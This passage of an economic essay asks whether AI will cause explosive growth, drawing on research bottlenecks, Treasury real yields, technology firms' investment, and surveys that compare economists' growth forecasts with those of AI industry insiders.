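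Outside the AI laboratories, scientists report that saving time at one stage of research shifts the delay to another. For *AI in Science: Early Insights*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. AI had made hypotheses easier to produce, but scientists still had to test them. This is the bottleneck argument applied to research, and it suggests that saving a sixth of scientists' time would not by itself make science advance a sixth faster.

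### What the industry still needs people for

AI research faces a similar delay, because testing new ideas requires experiments that run on chips. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as agents remove other limits. The number of experiments per OpenAI researcher reached a record in August 2026, but the company had also acquired more computing power by then, so the record can't be attributed to agents alone.

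Producing more chips requires physical factories. Memory made up 63 percent of AI chips' component costs by May 2026, up from 52 percent in early 2024, and only a few companies make it. People build the chip plants, maintain their equipment and produce many of the materials. An AI agent could help design a better chip or find a fault in a production line, but it cannot install a machine or pour concrete.

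Data centres need construction workers and electricians as well as chips. A typical one-gigawatt centre costs $38 billion to build, according to *The finances of AI*, and needs as much power as a large power station produces. Companies have to order turbines and transformers, connect them to the grid and obtain permission, and a delay at any of these steps can leave finished servers unused.

The AI companies' own payrolls don't include most of this labour. Anthropic earned about $14 million per employee and OpenAI about $6.5 million by May 2026, more than any other technology company in the Forbes Global 2000, a ranking of large public companies. Much of that revenue goes to cloud providers, which pay builders and chip makers. The Stanford lab's network-adjusted capital share for electronics was not rising in July, so it also gives no sign that machines are replacing people in making machines.

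The industry can grow quickly while it is small, even though it needs people, because it can hire from the rest of the economy. Suppose it employs 1 percent of workers and grows 50 percent a year, and each unit of output keeps requiring the same amount of human work. It would need half of all workers in under ten years. If the work needed per unit fell by 20 percent a year, it would take more than twenty years to reach that share. The work per unit would have to fall by at least a third a year for the industry to keep growing at 50 percent without ever running short of people.

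## What asset prices and forecasters expect

The price of a thirty-year bond depends on what investors expect over the next thirty years. If they thought the compute industry's growth would spread to the whole economy, interest rates should rise now, long before output does.

### Why expected growth raises interest rates

People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save today and more reason to borrow. With fewer lenders and more borrowers, interest rates rise until the two sides match. The usual formula is

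r = ρ + γg.

Here r is the real interest rate, or the interest rate after inflation, and ρ measures how impatient people are. People expect consumption per person to grow at rate g, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to them as they get richer. If γ is 1, someone who becomes twice as rich gets half as much benefit from an extra dollar.

If ρ is 1 percent and γ is 1, expected growth of 2 percent gives an interest rate of 3 percent, and expected growth of 10 percent gives 11 percent. If γ is 2, the same rise in expected growth lifts the rate from 5 to 21 percent.

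Fear of extinction would also raise interest rates. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) shows that "doom" (human extinction) and "bliss" (growth so fast that it ends scarcity) affect bond prices in the same way, because the money a bond pays would be useless after either one. A high interest rate could therefore reflect an expectation of either outcome.

Bond yields are a much better guide to investors' beliefs when investors are confident in them. With ρ at 1 percent and γ at 1, if growth will stay at 2 percent for ten years and may then jump to 10 percent for the next twenty, the thirty-year rate depends on how likely investors think the jump is.

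| Chance of the jump | Thirty-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 4.7% |
| 100% | 8.3% |

The rate rises slowly at first because a bond is worth most to its owner if the jump never comes. As long as that remains likely, investors will pay nearly the old price.

### What Treasury yields show

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out in an online essay that real interest rates for thirty to fifty years ahead were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. They later developed the argument into an academic paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). Andrews and Farboodi report that the later research also compares countries, and finds higher real interest rates where people expect faster growth and where growth is actually faster. This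 supports the formula for ordinary differences in growth, but it is weaker evidence that investors could foresee a change no country has been through.

Yields are no longer so low. Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS) are U.S. government bonds whose value rises with consumer prices, so their yield is a real interest rate. On November 23, 2026, they yielded 2.58 percent for five years, 2.78 percent for ten and 3.19 percent for thirty, according to the German market report *US-Anleihen* (2026). Four days earlier, the Treasury had sold ten-year TIPS at 2.903 percent, the highest yield at such an auction since July 2002. A year before, the auction yield was 1.843 percent, according to *Treasury Auction Results* (2025).

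If γ is 1 and expected growth explained this whole rise of about one percentage point, investors would have raised their forecast of annual growth over the next decade by about one point. That would be a large revision, but the growth they expected would still be far from explosive. Yields are also about what the formula gives for ordinary growth of 2 percent.

The gap between ten- and thirty-year yields implies a real rate of roughly 3.4 percent for the twenty years after 2036. With ρ at 1 percent and γ at 1, that corresponds to growth of 2.4 percent a year. This estimate is probably too high, because lenders usually want a higher rate for tying up their money for so long. Investors as a group are apparently not counting on an era of computation-driven growth by mid-century.

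Investors may still think a transition is possible. With the same ρ and γ, the thirty-year yield is consistent with about a 7 percent chance of the jump in the table. If ρ is 0.5 percent, the chance is about 23 percent. Nobody knows ρ precisely enough to tell from yields whether investors consider a transition merely unlikely or almost impossible.

### Other reasons for yields to rise

In July, the Stanford lab's tracker had already rated real interest rates as mild evidence for a transformation, but much of their recent rise has a more ordinary explanation. Ten-year real yields rose from 2.66 to 2.91 percent between November 9 and 13, while investors' inflation expectations hardly changed. An earlier report in the same outlet, also headed *US-Anleihen* (2026), attributes the increase to expectations that the Federal Reserve would raise its interest rate. Investors' views on growth in the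 2040s are unlikely to have changed that much in a week.

Government deficits push yields up too, because the Treasury has to offer higher yields to sell more bonds. After it announced in August that it would double its purchases of its own long-term bonds, thirty-year yields briefly fell by about 0.09 percentage points (Enna, 2026, *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*). The 2.973% real yield on thirty-year TIPS was still the highest for that maturity since October 2001.

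AI could also be raising interest rates because companies need so much money for data centres. In *Bond yields may finally be baking in an AI world*, the Reuters columnist Dolan cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of $7.6 trillion of AI investment over five years. He argues that this demand for savings, together with the productivity gains investors expect, is raising long-term rates. Heavy borrowing on its own would push rates up even if the data centres turned out to be useless, but the effect would fade when construction slowed.

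Dolan also reports an objection from Dario Perkins, an economist at the research firm TS Lombard. Perkins doubts that interest rates can stay high unless workers' share of income recovers, because that share has moved closely with estimates of the neutral interest rate (the real rate at which an economy is in balance). A computational era would break this pattern by combining high rates with a low workers' share. In 2026 real yields reached their highest level in over twenty years while American workers' share of income fell to a record low, but tighter monetary policy and higher markups could produce the same combination.

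Real yields were also a poor guide to growth the last time they were much higher. The ten-year real yield peaked at 4.41 percent in January 2000, near the height of the internet boom, but productivity growth fell back to its old rate within five years.

### Why yields could miss a coming transition

Interest rates reflect the views of people with a lot of money to invest, and few of them may expect explosive growth. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin, one of the three economists behind the interest-rate argument, discussed why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not yet shown up in rates. Investors who expect explosive growth could in principle profit by betting against bonds. If real yields rose from 3.2 to 8 percent, a thirty-year bond worth $100 would fall to about $46. But these investors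 might have to wait ten years for yields to rise, and could lose heavily if yields fell in the meantime.

Risk can also hold rates down, because some people will save more as a precaution if they think AI may make them rich or make them lose their jobs. For example, if γ is 3 and consumption is certain to grow 2 percent, the formula gives a rate of about 7 percent. If consumption is equally likely to grow 10 percent or fall 6 percent, average growth is the same but the rate drops to about 3 percent.

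Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. The formula treats growth only as having more to consume. If AI led to treatments that added healthy years of life, people might save more today because they would want more money in the future, even if they expected to be richer then.

Other effects could strengthen the link between AI and interest rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a world in which each household's share of automated labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. In the model, households compete for wealth before then, which raises interest rates substantially. Because some effects strengthen the link and others weaken it, a given yield is consistent with more than one forecast.

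Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by looking at how yields change around news about AI. Andrews and Farboodi studied 15 dates in 2023 and 2024 on which leading laboratories released major models. Treasury yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average and stayed lower for at least 15 trading days. In their model, this fall means that a typical release led investors to expect slower growth, a lower chance of doom or bliss, or both.

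That would be a strange response to better AI, and the evidence for it is fragile. The changes are measured from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after, so the periods overlap, cover much of the two years, and include a lot of other economic news. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reproduces the result but finds that yields rose by roughly 0.1 points around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The total effect across both kinds of release is hard to distinguish from zero.

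Share prices are also hard to interpret. Andrews and Farboodi note that AI companies could become very profitable by doing workers' jobs slightly more cheaply, without making the economy grow much faster.

### What technology companies' spending implies

Wachter and Wachter calculate how much more productive AI must have become for large technology companies' investment not to lose money. The five companies they track are on course to spend about $2.45 trillion from 2024 to 2027, so the required increase is large.

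They assume that when AI capital becomes B times as productive, companies want B times as much of it. The companies buy the extra capital in the first year and replace what wears out in the next three. Total spending then implies

B = (I/K + 1 − d) / (1 + 3d),

where I is that spending, K is the companies' $620 billion of pre-boom capital, and d is its 25 percent yearly depreciation. B comes to about 2.7. The same calculation for individual companies gives anything from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle.

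This claim is about a change that has already happened in a small part of the economy. The AI sector produced about 3 percent of American output before the boom, so making it 2.7 times as large adds only about 5 percent to GDP. In the model, faster growth requires further booms of the same size. Wachter and Wachter assume a 50 percent chance of one in 2029 and another 50 percent chance in 2030.

| Scenario | Further booms | Chance | AI sector's share of output | Extra GDP by 2030 | Extra growth (% a year) |
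|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 8% | 5% | 0.8 |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19% | 20% | 2.6 |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 39% | 58% | 6.8 |

The last column shows the gain as an annual rate, compounded over seven years. With about 2.5 percent of ordinary growth added, even the "singularity" scenario gives growth of roughly 9 percent a year, far short of explosive growth.

The probabilities come from an assumption, not from the investment data. Wachter and Wachter chose 50 percent because it represents the greatest uncertainty about a yes-or-no event. Someone equally unsure about AI could consider a boom of this size unusual and choose 10 percent, which would cut the chance of the singularity scenario from 25 percent to 1 percent.

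After 2030 they assume a 4 percent chance of another boom each year, which they infer from the stock market. Dividends are about 1 percent of share prices, so if investors require a real return of 8 percent, they must expect dividends to grow about 7 percent a year. A 4 percent yearly chance of a 2.7-fold jump gives average growth of about 7 percent. But companies also return money by buying back their own shares, which makes dividends per share grow faster than total profits, so the true chance of a boom is probably lower. Even at 4 percent, 44 percent of the simulated futures contain no further boom in the twenty years after 2030.

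The factor of 2.7 is also open to doubt. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers may be caught up in a bubble, as they were when they laid too much fibre-optic cable in the 1990s, or that each company may be investing as if it will win most of the market. If a third of the spending is a mistake, the factor drops to about 1.9. Wachter and Wachter also add the AI sector's output to everything else's as if the two were interchangeable, which leaves out bottlenecks that could reduce the gain in GDP. They say that the boom is visible in investment but not yet in productivity, and that if it never appears in productivity, the spending will be the largest misallocation of capital in history.

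Their model strengthens the case that interest rates could fail to reflect a transition. Once AI dominates the economy, future booms add 3.7 percentage points to expected yearly growth in consumption. Yet with a risk aversion of 3, the safe interest rate rises by only about half a point, because investors can't count on a boom with a 4 percent chance each year. The extra return they demand for holding risky assets rises by about 3 points. Faster growth would also make government debt easier to repay, which could lower Treasury yields by 0.2 to 0.4 points.

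### What economists and AI experts predict

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public. They answered between mid-October 2025 and the end of February 2026, so their answers don't reflect the rapid progress in AI since then.

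The researchers described different scenarios for 2030 and asked which would be closest to the truth. In the moderate scenario, AI can help run research laboratories and complete coding tasks that would take a person five days. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms all humans at many tasks and runs companies as well as a competent chief executive, while robots do nearly all industrial work faster than people. Economists gave the moderate scenario a 47 percent chance and the rapid one 14 percent, for a combined 61 percent. The other groups put the combined chance between 55 and 62 percent.

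Respondents expected these advances to have little effect on growth. The median forecast was 2.5 percent a year in every group, including employees of AI companies. The abstract of the working paper, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, compares this with typical official and private forecasts of 2.0 percent for the medium run and 1.7 percent for the long run.

Economists expected growth of only 3.5 percent in the rapid scenario, about as fast as the United States grew from 1992 to 2001. Their 80 percent range for 2050 runs from 1 to 7 percent. They also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62.6 percent to 55 percent by 2050, and attributed about half of the drop to AI. That decline would take about half a percentage point off yearly growth, so they must expect output per worker to rise faster than it would need to if the share held steady.

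The economists who explained their forecasts cited several obstacles to growth, including slow adoption, shortages of chips and power, ageing populations and international conflict. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect modest growth in 2030, but a much weaker one for 2050, twenty years after robots have learned to do nearly all industrial work. By then, growth of only 3.5 percent requires either a lasting bottleneck or machines that are expensive to reproduce. The respondents with the highest growth forecasts expected AI to produce major scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh these obstacles.

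The public's growth forecasts seem to depend on how researchers ask for them. The median answers in the Anthropic Institute's survey of American adults implied growth of about 5.4 percent a year by 2030, roughly twice the public's median in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey.

### The gap between economists and AI insiders

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham 2025) collects 14 published estimates of how much AI will add to yearly growth. Twelve are below 3 percentage points, and Acemoglu's is the lowest, at 0.07. The other two are 18 percent, from a 2024 model by Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which machines can do all work within twenty years, and 30 percent, from Epoch AI's GATE simulation. Both are total growth rates, so the added growth is a few points smaller, and both are model results, not personal predictions. Ege Erdil, who led the work on GATE, said he did not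 expect American growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years.

The low estimates are similar partly because they share assumptions. Those from Acemoglu, the IMF and the Penn Wharton Budget Model are all based on the assumption that only 23 percent of the tasks AI could do will be profitable to automate, a figure from a single 2024 study. A European Central Bank estimate also uses Acemoglu's method. If 23 percent is too low for today's AI, several of these forecasts are too low.

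Prominent people in the AI industry expect much faster growth. Moll and Imas quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that AI could push growth to 10 to 15 percent a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, as predicting 30 percent or more within a decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for the economy to double, perhaps repeatedly, in the 2030s. Elon Musk has said the economy will probably double in five or six years, which would take growth of 12 to 15 percent a year. All four are predicting a coming transition, and none of their forecasts implies that the whole economy is already growing at a new rate.

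Moll and Imas suspect that insiders generalise from their own surroundings, where AI has changed work faster than almost anywhere else. Insiders know more about unreleased models, but that mainly helps them predict what AI will be able to do. The economists in the survey already gave very capable AI a fair chance and still expected modest growth. The two groups disagree more about how such AI would affect the economy, and working at an AI laboratory is less of an advantage on that question.

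The insiders' forecasts of 10 to 15 percent growth by the early 2030s will be much easier to test than forecasts of a small increase. They will have failed if American growth is still near 2.5 percent by then. By the earlier formula, it could take about a century of data to show that growth had risen from 2.0 to 2.5 percent.
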